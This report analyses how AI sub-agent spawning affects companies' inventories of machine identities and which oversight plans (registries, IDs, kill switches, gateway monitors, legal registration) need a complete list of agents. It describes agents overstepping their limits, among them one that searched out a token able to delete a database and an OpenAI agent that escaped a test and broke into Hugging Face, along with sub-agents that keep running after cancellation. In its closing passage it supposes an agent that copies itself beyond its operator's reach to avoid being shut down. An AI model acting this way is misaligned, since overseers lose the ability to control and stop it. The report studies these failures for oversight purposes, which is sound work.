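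## Does sub-agent spawning make the problem worse?

Sub-agents probably make it harder for a company to keep track of its machine identities, mainly because some may leave behind keys or scheduled jobs that last for years. Most sub-agents probably stop within minutes or hours, so even a large number of them adds little to the total that is unlisted at any one time. Many also use their parent's credentials, which makes it hard to tell which sub-agent did what. No published study appears to have measured how much sub-agents add to the number of identities that companies have lost track of.

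### How a parent starts a sub-agent

Suppose a developer at the furniture retailer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, why the checkout page is slow. Anthropic's documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. The main agent reads short descriptions of the available types of sub-agent and decides to delegate a side task, such as searching the server logs.
2. It calls a tool named Agent and writes a message describing the task.
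3. Claude Code starts a second model loop with its own instructions. This sub-agent receives the task message and usually the project's standing instructions, but not the conversation so far.
4. The sub-agent works on the task, by default in the background while the main agent carries on.
5. The sub-agent returns a final report, and Claude Code removes it from the panel of running sub-agents.

The main agent can do all this without asking the developer, who may not know in advance how many sub-agents a request will produce.

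Products differ in what a sub-agent inherits. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes sub-agents that receive all of their parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent gets only a little of its parent's memory, but a kind called a fork starts with the entire conversation.

Sub-agents usually inherit their parent agent's tools unless someone restricts them. Claude Code's sub-agents get most of the main agent's tools. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a sub-agent uses the same tool servers as its parent unless its settings name others, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. It also inherits the parent's sandbox policy, the rules for what an agent may access on the computer.

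Sub-agents can inherit credentials even when nobody intends it. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that every sub-agent can fall back on a shared set of login details, and that no setting prevents this. *Quine* (2026) describes a system in which each agent runs as an ordinary operating-system process and a child agent inherits its parent's environment variables, named values that programs often use to hold API keys. The retailer's inventory could therefore list one key that dozens of agents can use.

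A sub-agent normally ends when it finishes its task, but in Claude Code the main agent can resume it with its full history, and the transcript is kept for 30 days by default. A stopped agent still counts as unlisted if someone could restart it with working credentials, so a sub-agent that ran for five minutes could count as unlisted for a month.

A sub-agent with the same owner and access as the main agent doesn't need its own inventory entry. Cai and colleagues also describe persistent sub-agents, which stay active for long-running duties. Those should have their own entries, because someone may need to switch one off after everyone has forgotten the task that produced it.

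### How large teams of agents have become

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. Each worked in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) without internet access, and all their requests to the model went through one gateway. Anthropic had earlier tried running whole teams on a single machine, but more than half of its 100-agent runs exhausted the machine's memory, disk or processor and had to stop or restart.

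OpenAI ran a team of agents about ten times larger. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running at the same time solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, finishing about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic (2026) lists for Claude Fable 5.2, that output would cost about $5.2 million, so few companies are likely to run such a team routinely.

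These two teams are evidence of how many agents can work together, but not of how many sub-agents a single agent will start if left alone. Anthropic set the size of its team in advance, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether any of its agents started others.

Products that anyone can use have much lower limits, and developers keep changing them. Anthropic first allowed Claude Code's sub-agents to start their own sub-agents in June 2026, and the third-party guide claudefa.st reported a cap of five levels. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), Anthropic turned this nesting off by default in July and limited a session to 20 sub-agents at once. By late November, nesting was on again, with a default limit of three levels.

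| Product | Default levels of sub-agents | Default limit on how many run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active children per agent |

The Codex figures come from *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's guidance. Users can change the limits in all three products. OpenClaw's defaults in principle allow one agent to have 3,905 descendants at once (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Claude Code allows far fewer at once but has no limit on the total over a session, so a long session could still start thousands of sub-agents.

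It is harder to find out how much spawning happens in everyday work. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. That could mean a few agents working all day or hundreds working for minutes each, so the figure can't be converted into a number of agents.

### Why lifetime matters as much as number

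A simple formula gives the number of unlisted identities that exist at any one time:

*U* = *a*(1 − *r*)*L*

Here *U* is the number of unlisted identities, *a* is the number created per month, *r* is the share that the organization registers, and *L* is the mean lifetime in months. Suppose the retailer creates 1,000 identities a month and registers 90 percent of them, leaving 100 unlisted each month. If these last 50 months on average, the retailer will eventually have 100 × 50 = 5,000 unlisted identities. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when only the lifetime varies.

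| Mean lifetime | Unlisted identities at any one time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14 |
| 1 week | 23 |
| 50 months | 5,000 |

If each identity lasted an hour, the retailer would usually have no unlisted identities, even though it still fails to register 100 a month. It would have to create identities 36,000 times as fast to have 5,000 unlisted at once. This is the main reason a large number of sub-agents doesn't prove there is a large inventory problem.

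Some agents last longer than an hour. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that a swarm ran for a week without human intervention while building a web browser. Even if its agents lasted a week, the retailer would have only 23 unlisted identities.

The formula assumes that the retailer has been creating identities at a steady rate for much longer than they last. In the 50-month example, the retailer could have at most 1,200 unlisted identities after the first year. *L* should be the mean lifetime of the unlisted identities alone, which may last longer than listed ones because nobody reviews them.

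Even when unlisted identities have a short average lifetime, a few long-lived ones can make up most of those that exist at any one time. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 unlisted identities last an hour and one lasts 50 months. The mean lifetime is then only about a day and a half, but the long-lived identities would make up 97 percent of the total at any one time. To predict how spawning affects an inventory, we therefore need to know how often a sub-agent leaves something long-lived behind.

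### What a tree of agents could leave behind

Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each of these starts three more, and so on for five levels. The first agent has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 descendants. If the retailer runs this agent 50 times a day, it starts 544,500 sub-agents in a 30-day month. If one in 1,000 leaves behind an unlisted process, scheduled job or key, the retailer ends up with about 545 more of these each month.

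All these numbers are illustrative, including the rate of 1 in 1,000, which nobody has measured. The result is very sensitive to depth:

| Levels | Descendants per run | Sub-agents per month | Remnants per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 39 | 58,500 | 58.5 |
| 5 | 363 | 544,500 | 544.5 |

Cutting the depth from five levels to three, Claude Code's current default, would prevent 89 percent of the remnants. Real agents probably rarely fill every branch of the tree, so the last row is closer to a worst case for this kind of agent than to a forecast.

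The number of remnants that exist at once also depends on how long each kind lasts. If all 545 were processes that ran for a day before someone restarted the computer, about 18 would exist at once. If they were keys that lasted 50 months, the total would eventually exceed 27,000. Keys could plausibly last several years, because owners are slow to revoke even leaked ones.

However, some of these remnants might have appeared without any spawning. If a task requires a temporary key, a single agent could create it and fail to delete it just as a sub-agent could, leaving the retailer with one stray key either way. Spawning makes the inventory worse only if a task leaves more remnants when several agents share it.

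One reason to expect spawning to make the problem worse is that a parent sees little of its sub-agents' work. According to claudefa.st, a Claude Code parent receives a sub-agent's final text but none of its tool calls. If the text doesn't mention a temporary key the sub-agent created, the parent has no reason to delete it. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from its direct children, so news of a key created at the fifth level has to pass through five reports to reach the main agent. If each report had an 80 percent chance of including it, the main agent would learn of the key about 33 percent of the time (0.8^5).

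A single agent doing a long task can also forget what it did at the start. Sub-agents might do better, because a narrow task gives them less to remember.

### One identity or many

A company that uses sub-agents has to decide whether each one gets its own identity or uses its parent's. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that each sub-agent should have its own identity and receive only the tools and data its task requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identities that are valid for minutes, each with a token naming the person the agent works for, its task, its budget and an expiry time. With separate identities, the company could see which sub-agent had misbehaved and stop it without stopping the others.

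The drawback is the number of identities, which in the five-level example would be 544,500 new ones a month. If each were valid for 15 minutes, only about 189 would be active at once on average (544,500 × 0.25 hours / 720 hours), a manageable number. But the retailer would also need records of the expired ones to trace an identifier in last month's logs. If it instead used ordinary service accounts with no expiry date, it would have more than six million within a year.

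When agents share an identity, the inventory stays short but the logs become much less useful. If the retailer's pricing agent and its 363 descendants share a service account, and that account deletes a table of prices, any of the 364 agents could have done it. Revoking the account's key would stop all of them, including those halfway through useful work.

The agent software may record which agent started which. According to claudefa.st, each nested agent in Claude Code has an ID and a record of its parent's ID, so a company that collects this data can view a run as a tree. But the log of the database that received the deletion command would still show only the shared account. To find the agent responsible, the retailer would have to match entries across the two sets of logs, which is difficult when dozens of agents are working at once.

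Giving sub-agents separate identities does not limit what they can do unless someone also narrows their permissions. Some tokens can record the whole chain of delegation from the user to the sub-agent, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce anyone's authority along it.

The dilemma is less severe if sub-agents, like running copies of an agent, have their own identifiers in the logs but not in the inventory. Someone would still have to notice when a sub-agent became permanent, such as one that kept running to watch a competitor's prices.

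### Sub-agents that keep running

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents may continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after someone stops their parent agent. It recommends that the parent pass on the shutdown order, and that sub-agents have time limits and a cap on their number in case the order never reaches them.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether cancelling a run stops it in six widely used agent frameworks. The tests used no AI model because they examined the software around the model. In each test, a tool began an action, the test cancelled the run, and a log recorded whether the action took effect after the framework reported the cancellation.

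In all five Python frameworks, the action still took effect if the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of the program that the framework couldn't interrupt. Khan also tested three of them with a tool written so that it could be interrupted, and all three stopped it. The sixth framework, for JavaScript, failed to stop even that kind of tool. So whether "cancel" works can depend on a technical detail that the person pressing the button is unlikely to know.

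*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls built into agent frameworks and protocols. In OpenAI's toolkit, tools that can't be interrupted continue after a cancellation. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps. A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, has a cancel command, but according to its documentation, "success is not guaranteed". A2A also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time.

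Khan measured single actions already under way, not sub-agents that continued for hours. One extra action may do little harm, but it could create a key. The retailer's records would then show that somebody had cancelled the run, and nobody would think to look for a key created afterwards.

Khan searched the frameworks' public bug reports to see whether such failures happen outside tests, and found 13 direct cases of stop controls failing. Two concerned cancellation. In one, a workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out. Other users complained that cancellation did not reach the deepest active agent. Khan treats the 13 cases as a minimum and doesn't estimate a rate, since most users never file a report.

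Users of coding agents have also reported leftover processes:

- SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* summarizes a report that Claude Code's sub-agents stayed in memory after their parent session had crashed, timed out or closed normally.
- theQuert, in *cc-reaper*, offers a tool for cleaning up such processes, and says they often take 200 to 400 megabytes each and can add up to more than 7 gigabytes in a day.
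- *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) found that when a Codex sub-agent finished, the tool servers started for it continued to run.
- In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes four test programs that an agent had started. They ran for 19 to 25 hours or more, and the editor didn't show them.

These reports show that leftover processes occur, but not how often, and the developers may since have fixed the faults. Many of these processes are not agents; a test program stuck in a loop, for example, has no language model choosing its actions. A leftover tool server is a bigger concern because it may hold a working login to a database. Still, most leftover processes end when someone restarts the computer, and their owners often notice them sooner because the computer slows down.

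Scheduled jobs and background sessions can keep running after the user stops watching them, even when the software works correctly. Anthropic designed Claude Code's agent view, a screen for managing several sessions, so that sessions continue after the user closes it. Repeating jobs that a user sets up in a cloud session normally stop when the session's container shuts down. In November 2026, Anthropic's changelog listed a new notice that tells users this and offers them a version that keeps running. The same changelog also lists a warning that appears when a new scheduled task receives connectors (links to outside services) that the user did not ask for.

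A scheduled task with access that nobody requested closely resembles sales-sync. It uses little memory, it does useful work at first, and no routine event ends it. Anthropic removes some scheduling tools from ordinary sub-agents, but a sub-agent with command-line access might still be able to schedule a job with a standard command.

### The comparison with containers

Containers are the best reason to doubt that sub-agents will add much to sprawl. Cloud platforms start and stop huge numbers of them, and most of those in Sysdig's data ran for a minute or less. Nobody has to inventory them by hand, because the platform that starts each container also records it and removes it afterwards.

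Software for sub-agents can do the same. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that use small models, by default tracks each sub-agent in its parent, cleans up when it finishes, and gives it half of its parent's time limit. If the main agent had an hour and a framework halved the limit at each of five levels below it, a sub-agent at the lowest level would have less than two minutes (60 / 2^5 minutes).

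Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents is an even better example. Each agent had its own virtual machine behind one gateway, so Anthropic could count its agents without asking the lead agent how many helpers it had. Shutting down a virtual machine would also end any process still running inside it.

Many companies may not want deep trees of agents. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* advises keeping most work at one level because deeper nesting multiplies costs. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had instructed Claude not to start sub-agents unless the user asked for them. But Anthropic later returned to three levels, which suggests that developers have not settled on fewer sub-agents. Falling prices would also make cost a weaker reason to avoid deep nesting.

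The comparison with containers works less well for anything a sub-agent creates outside its container. Suppose a sub-agent needs to read the retailer's sales data and creates a key on the cloud platform to do so. When it finishes, the container is deleted on schedule, but the key keeps working. An ordinary program could leave a key behind too, but usually only if its developer had written code to create one. A sub-agent can decide on its own to create one, much as the agent at PocketOS searched for a token.

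A container platform also covers only the containers it starts. If an employee runs a coding agent on a laptop, the company's platform has no record of the agent's sub-agents. The laptop's operating system lists every running process, which is how the Cursor user found the four test programs, but the list doesn't include what each process is for or who needs it.

Even the software that started a sub-agent can have an inaccurate list of what is running. *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, a report by another Cursor user, describes sub-agents that had ended but that the editor still showed as working, even after a restart. The earlier Cursor report described the opposite error, in which programs were running but not listed. Automatic tracking avoids the weekend omission that kept sales-sync off the inventory, but somebody still has to compare the list with what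 is actually running.

### How to measure the effect of spawning

Public incident reports can't show the effect of spawning, since most forgotten credentials never appear in them. It would be more useful to run an experiment in which researchers randomly assign several hundred similar tasks, each starting in an identical environment, to agents that may start no sub-agents, one level of sub-agents, or three levels. They would list all processes, scheduled jobs, accounts, keys and permissions before each task and again a week after it, then check which of the new ones the task still needed and whether the main agent had reported them.

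Random assignment matters because people probably use sub-agents for their larger tasks, which would leave more behind anyway. The researchers should also count remnants per task, not only per sub-agent. If an agent working alone left one stray key in every 10 tasks, and a team of 39 sub-agents left two in every 10, the team's rate per agent would be far lower, but the company would have twice as many stray keys.

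Detecting rare remnants would take a fairly large experiment. If researchers found none among 3,000 sub-agents, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Nine runs of the five-level tree would include enough sub-agents. However, sub-agents in the same run tend to share instructions and may all make the same mistake, so hundreds of small runs would provide better evidence than nine large ones.

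Companies that already record parent and child IDs could count how often sub-agents kept acting after their parent had ended, and measure how long they continued. This would give a first estimate of *L* for stray sub-agents, though it would miss any key or scheduled job left behind by a sub-agent that stopped on time.

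## Which oversight plans need to know every agent?

Most plans for overseeing AI agents still work if one agent is missing from the list. The main exceptions are plans that must stop every copy of a dangerous agent. Tracing, registration and most company rules become less effective as more agents go unlisted, sometimes by more than the share of unlisted agents would suggest. Other plans need no list because they work at a chokepoint, a place agents must pass through to act, such as a model provider, credential issuer or network gateway. But without a list, a company using a chokepoint may have to stop useful agents along with faulty ones.

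A small gap in an inventory matters much more if unlisted agents are more likely to be faulty than listed ones. That difference seems plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it. Even if it exists, a forgotten agent is far more likely to cause a data breach than a catastrophe.

### Registration and agent identifiers

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that society needs to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examine three ways to find out: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar case and adds that visibility is still limited.

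The visibility paper relies mainly on deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users. A deployer already sees its agents' inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers without waiting for each user to register. The paper predicted that deployers would account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That argument is weaker now that people can download capable models such as Kimi K3.

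*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance", which is roughly one chat session, and linking it to information such as past incidents. The paper does not assume a complete list of instances, and accepts that deployers can't detect every new one. For example, a user might combine two hosted assistants into a larger system on a home computer. The paper recommends limited experiments and says that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many financial transactions they can make.

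One of their examples shows why IDs are useful even if many agents lack them. An agent that recommends products and reading material malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block it, but the agent can move on to the next. If the agent carries an ID, several forums can report the same ID to the deployer, which can investigate and shut the agent down. The forums don't need a list of agents to do this, and it doesn't matter how many other agents have no ID.

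A partial registry could still shrink over time. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) imagines 100 fishing boats warned about whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while the other ten return with fish, so fewer captains may heed the next warning. If registered agents faced checks that unregistered ones escaped, owners would have a similar reason to stop registering their agents. Limiting what agents can do without an ID would give owners a reason to register them.

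### Shutting down faulty agents

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed that users should always be able to shut down an agent and any sub-agents it has started. If a user can't or won't, the deployer or the owner of the computer chips could step in. The paper says they may need to know "roughly" which agent jobs they are running to do this. That is much less than an inventory, since a data center could stop the furniture retailer's pricing agent without knowing that it sets prices, as long as it could identify the job.

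In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so.

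*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that would let officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "loss of control" for a later stage, when a model can no longer be reliably directed, modified or shut down. The bill would let officials act before that point. It was still pending in September, when OpenAI told lawmakers it was building automated shutdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

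Whether a shutdown requires a list of agents depends on where the model runs. If a provider switches off a model on its own servers, it cuts off every agent that relies on that model, listed or not. A developer can't do the same for a model that people have downloaded, because someone would have to find every copy, and any copy they missed could keep running.

The switch at the provider is also crude. Suppose 10,000 agents use a model and 10 of them are faulty. If the provider can't tell them apart, it has to stop the 9,990 that work properly along with the 10 that don't. Stopping even a faulty agent can do harm. OpenAI's 2023 paper gives the example of a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. Even an ordinary interruption can leave a task half done, such as when an agent has invited only two of the five people needed for a meeting.

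The administrator who found sales-sync faced the same choice on a smaller scale. Officials deciding whether to cut off a model used by thousands of hospitals and banks would have even more reason to hesitate. The switch would work without an inventory, but a good one would show them which agents to spare and whom to warn. Operators would also need it to check for tasks that continued after cancellation.

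### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

AI companies run large numbers of agents themselves, some on models they haven't released. Chan, Ezell and colleagues count an agent as deployed even if only its developer uses it, so their proposals cover these agents too.

The simplest form of internal monitoring is watching agents' traffic. OpenAI's 2023 paper describes a second AI system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and warns that this could double the cost of running the agent, or more. All the requests from Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents went through one gateway. A monitor at such a gateway can review agents that nobody has listed, but it misses any that use a different route, so the company still has to know its gateways.

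A list of agents becomes more important when the monitor has to judge whether an agent's actions are appropriate. If an agent opens the payroll database, that could be its job or a serious fault. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a common approach in which agents work freely within set limits and staff intervene when one exceeds them. Nobody has set limits for an unlisted agent, so staff can't use them to decide when to intervene.

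The Alliance overstates the case when it concludes that such controls work only with a complete and accurate inventory. A company that has set limits for 90 percent of its agents can still catch faults among them, and the gateway can apply a rule such as "no agent may delete backups" to every agent.

A monitor can detect some faults only by comparing several agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues give the example of agents that collude to keep prices high, which a monitor might detect from prices that move together. A monitor that covers a random 90 percent of agents will see both agents in 81 percent of pairs (0.9^2) and every agent in 59 percent of groups of five (0.9^5). It can therefore miss part of the evidence in the other 41 percent of those groups.

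The break-in at Hugging Face happened because the barrier between OpenAI's test of an agent and the internet failed. No inventory would have prevented it, since OpenAI was testing the agent at the time and knew it existed.

### Tracing an incident to a responsible party

*Who Governs the Machine?* sets out a procedure for investigating harm caused by an agent. Investigators would identify the agent, reconstruct what it did, work out which safeguards failed and assign responsibility to a person. To make this possible, every agent would have a permanent identifier and a named human owner.

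In any one incident, investigators need entries only for the agents involved. If 1 percent of agents are unlisted and they cause incidents as often as the rest, the procedure will fail in about 1 percent of incidents that involve a single agent.

Tracing an agent to its user will fail more often when agents delegate. In another example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user's agent starts sub-agents through several deployers and has them make scam calls. The phone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the user. If each link independently has a 90 percent chance of being recorded, a chain of three links will be complete about 73 percent of the time (0.9^3).

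Chan, Kolt and colleagues don't claim that IDs are essential here. Police could ask internet companies to trace the callers' addresses, and IDs might only save them time. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an internet address may not reliably identify a single agent. It suggests that login tokens and API keys could help, but this would work badly for agents that share a key.

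In 2024 the visibility paper noted that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Claude Code now records the parent of each nested agent, which partly solves the problem within a single product. The problem remains unsolved between organizations, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegation with several steps.

A wrong identification can be worse than none. If someone steals an agent's ID and commits fraud with it, the evidence points to an innocent user, who may not have the expertise to show that the ID system failed. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

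Knowing whose agent it was also doesn't show what the agent did. OpenAI acknowledged that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, but the company's letter to Congress didn't include a log of the attack. Representative Greg Casar called this "deeply concerning", according to the Deccan Chronicle. Even a complete log doesn't determine who should pay. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

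### Legal duties to register and log AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies to register certain AI systems in an EU database, but it will not be a list of agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal definition of an agent. The Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk and is subject to the strictest rules. A customer-service agent is usually subject to lighter requirements, such as transparency toward the people it deals with.

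The furniture retailer's support agent would therefore probably not be in the database. A hiring agent sold to 500 retailers would probably have one entry, for the product. Regulators could use the entry to find the provider, but not to count the agents or learn which were running.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed their timetable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain products that other EU laws already regulate.

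The delay happened partly because technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only the quality management standard had come out.

The Omnibus also changed the registration duty for providers that decide their system is not high-risk even though it operates in a listed field. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final law keeps it but requires less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

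Because of this small duty, a regulator that finds a hiring agent with no entry in the database knows that something is wrong. Without the duty, the entry could be missing either because the provider had properly claimed the exemption or because it had ignored the law, and the regulator could not tell which.

High-risk systems must also keep logs. A system records events whether or not it is on a central list, but a regulator still has to know whom to ask for the log.

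Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A company can't begin this inventory for an agent it doesn't know about. The inventory may be impossible even for a known agent if the agent's behavior changes over time in ways nobody can trace. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents of that kind cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

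Other countries require less than the EU. Otsuka and colleagues compared the EU with the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, Japan's AI law imposed no binding obligations, Singapore had published a model framework for governing agents, and China's measures concentrated on labeling AI-generated content. None of the measures they compared appears to require a register of every agent.

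### Which plans tolerate gaps

The table sorts these plans by what happens when some agents are missing from the list.

| Effect of missing agents | Plan | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fails if one is missed | Removing every copy of a dangerous model that people have downloaded | The last copy can still do the harm |
| Weakens as more are missed | Tracing incidents | Investigators can't identify unlisted agents, and long chains break more often |
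| Weakens as more are missed | Setting limits for each agent | Unlisted agents have no limits |
| Weakens as more are missed | Legal registration | Regulators see fewer of the systems they should check |
| Needs no list | Switching off a model at its provider | Every agent that relies on it stops |
| Needs no list | Monitoring traffic at a gateway | The monitor sees all agents that use the gateway |
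| Needs no list | Services that demand an ID | The service can refuse or limit agents without one |

A plan's place in the table can change with its aim. Suppose a downloaded model makes costly mistakes in invoices. A recall that removed 99 percent of the copies would prevent about 99 percent of the mistakes, so it would be well worth doing despite missing some.

A recall that misses one copy of an agent fails only if that copy could cause most of the harm or restore the others. A recall that covered 99.99 percent of 10,000 copies would miss one. If that copy could duplicate itself once a day, and each new copy could do the same, there would be 10,000 again in about two weeks (2^13.3 ≈ 10,000).

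Chokepoints also need a list, though a much shorter one. A company with 10,000 agents might use five model providers. Five providers are easier to track than 10,000 agents, but missing one provider could mean missing 2,000 agents.

### What a 1 percent gap amounts to

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and lists 99 percent of them, leaving 100 unlisted. Suppose also that one agent in 1,000 has a fault that could do serious damage. The expected number of faulty unlisted agents is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999^100).

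Now suppose unlisted agents are ten times as likely to be faulty, so one in 100 is. The expected number of faulty unlisted agents rises to 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of at least one rises to about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

In general, the expected number is

*E* = *N*(1 − *c*)*pk*

where *N* is the number of agents, *c* is coverage, *p* is the share of listed agents that are faulty, and *k* is how many times as likely an unlisted agent is to be faulty. All the figures here are illustrative.

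| Coverage | Unlisted agents | Faulty and unlisted, if *k* = 1 | Faulty and unlisted, if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 50 |

If unlisted agents have ten times the fault rate of listed ones, the effect is the same as having ten times as many unlisted agents. A company that wrongly assumed the two groups were alike could therefore raise its coverage from 90 to 99 percent and be no safer than it had expected to be at 90 percent.

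The fault rate also affects how well tracing works. With 99 percent coverage and *k* = 10, the company has about 9.9 faulty agents on its list and one off it. Unlisted agents make up 1 percent of all agents but about 9 percent of the faulty ones (1 / 10.9), so investigators would fail to identify the faulty agent about nine times as often as they would expect from the coverage figure.

These calculations treat each fault as independent, but OpenAI's 2023 paper warns that agents built on similar models can all fail in the same way at once. Suppose a model update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all 10,000 agents faulty. The expected number of faulty unlisted agents is still 0.1, but the company now has a 99.9 percent chance of having none and a 0.1 percent chance of having 100. It could go years without needing a recall, and the first one it needed would leave 100 faulty agents running.

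### Why unlisted agents may be more faulty

Haste can cause both problems. Because she had to finish by Monday, Lena kept sales-sync off the inventory and gave it too much access. The Cloud Security Alliance makes a similar point about agents that staff deploy outside the approved process, whose permissions may never have been reviewed.

Faults may also last longer in unlisted agents. Suppose faults appear equally often in all agents, but owners take an average of one month to fix them in listed agents and ten months in unlisted ones. An unlisted agent would then be about ten times as likely to be faulty at any given time.

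Misconduct can itself cause gaps in the record of agents. An agent that exceeds its instructions might start a process or create a key that nobody records, and a person who sets up an agent to do something forbidden has a reason not to register it.

But *k* might be below 1 for the faults that matter most. A sensible company lists its most powerful agents first, so the ones it misses may be mostly assistants that summarize email. Those assistants could have more faults than the listed agents and still do less damage, because they have less access.

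Researchers could measure the difference by auditing agents that companies had newly found, along with a random sample of agents already on their lists. One company would be too small a sample, since its 100 newly found agents would include only about one faulty agent even if *k* were 10. Among 3,000 newly found agents from 30 such companies, auditors would expect about 30 faulty ones if *k* were 10 and about three if it were 1.

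### From an unlisted agent to a catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a long nationwide power outage, an unlisted agent would need access to something dangerous, a way to cover its running costs, enough time, and the capability to do the damage. People would also have to fail to notice until it was too late. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

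Agents can obtain access that nobody meant to give them. The agent at PocketOS found a token that could delete a live database, and OpenAI's escaped agent reached several of Hugging Face's credentials. Both cases involved ordinary business systems. A power grid or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses would probably be much harder to get into, since its operators presumably guard it more carefully than a startup guards its web domains.

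Running costs are no obstacle for a small agent, but they are for a large team. Just the output of the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost millions of dollars at list prices. So a forgotten agent would probably have to stay small unless it found someone else's computers to run on.

The evidence that agents keep running after people lose track of them is mostly about credentials. Nearly two-thirds of the valid keys that leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026, but a key does nothing until somebody uses it. A Cursor user reported leftover programs that had run for about a day, but they were not agents. An agent on a nightly schedule could in principle run unnoticed for years, but it could also stop on its own, for example when the provider retires its model.

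Surveys of unknown agents don't fill this gap. In the Alliance's survey, 82 percent of organizations had found agents that the security or IT department didn't know about, but somebody in marketing, for example, may have been using those agents every day. Agents that nobody knows are running must be rarer, and no survey appears to have counted them.

The best models can now break into another company's systems, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A forgotten agent is more likely to use whatever cheap model its maker chose. But it could become more capable without its owner changing it, if the provider starts offering a newer model under the same name. *IDs for AI Systems* observed that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model, so an agent's owner might not know the model had changed.

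Companies do fail to notice problems for long periods. Microsoft took about two months to discover that intruders were reading its executives' email. The visibility paper describes a subtler danger, a slight bias in an agent that hires staff, which might become apparent only after years and across many companies.

People would notice a disaster on the scale of a failed power grid, so the important question is whether they could still stop the agent. According to OpenAI's 2023 paper, they might not be able to if the agent has copied its own code to computers its operator can't reach, or if society depends on the system so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. None of the forgotten credentials in the published incidents led to either situation.

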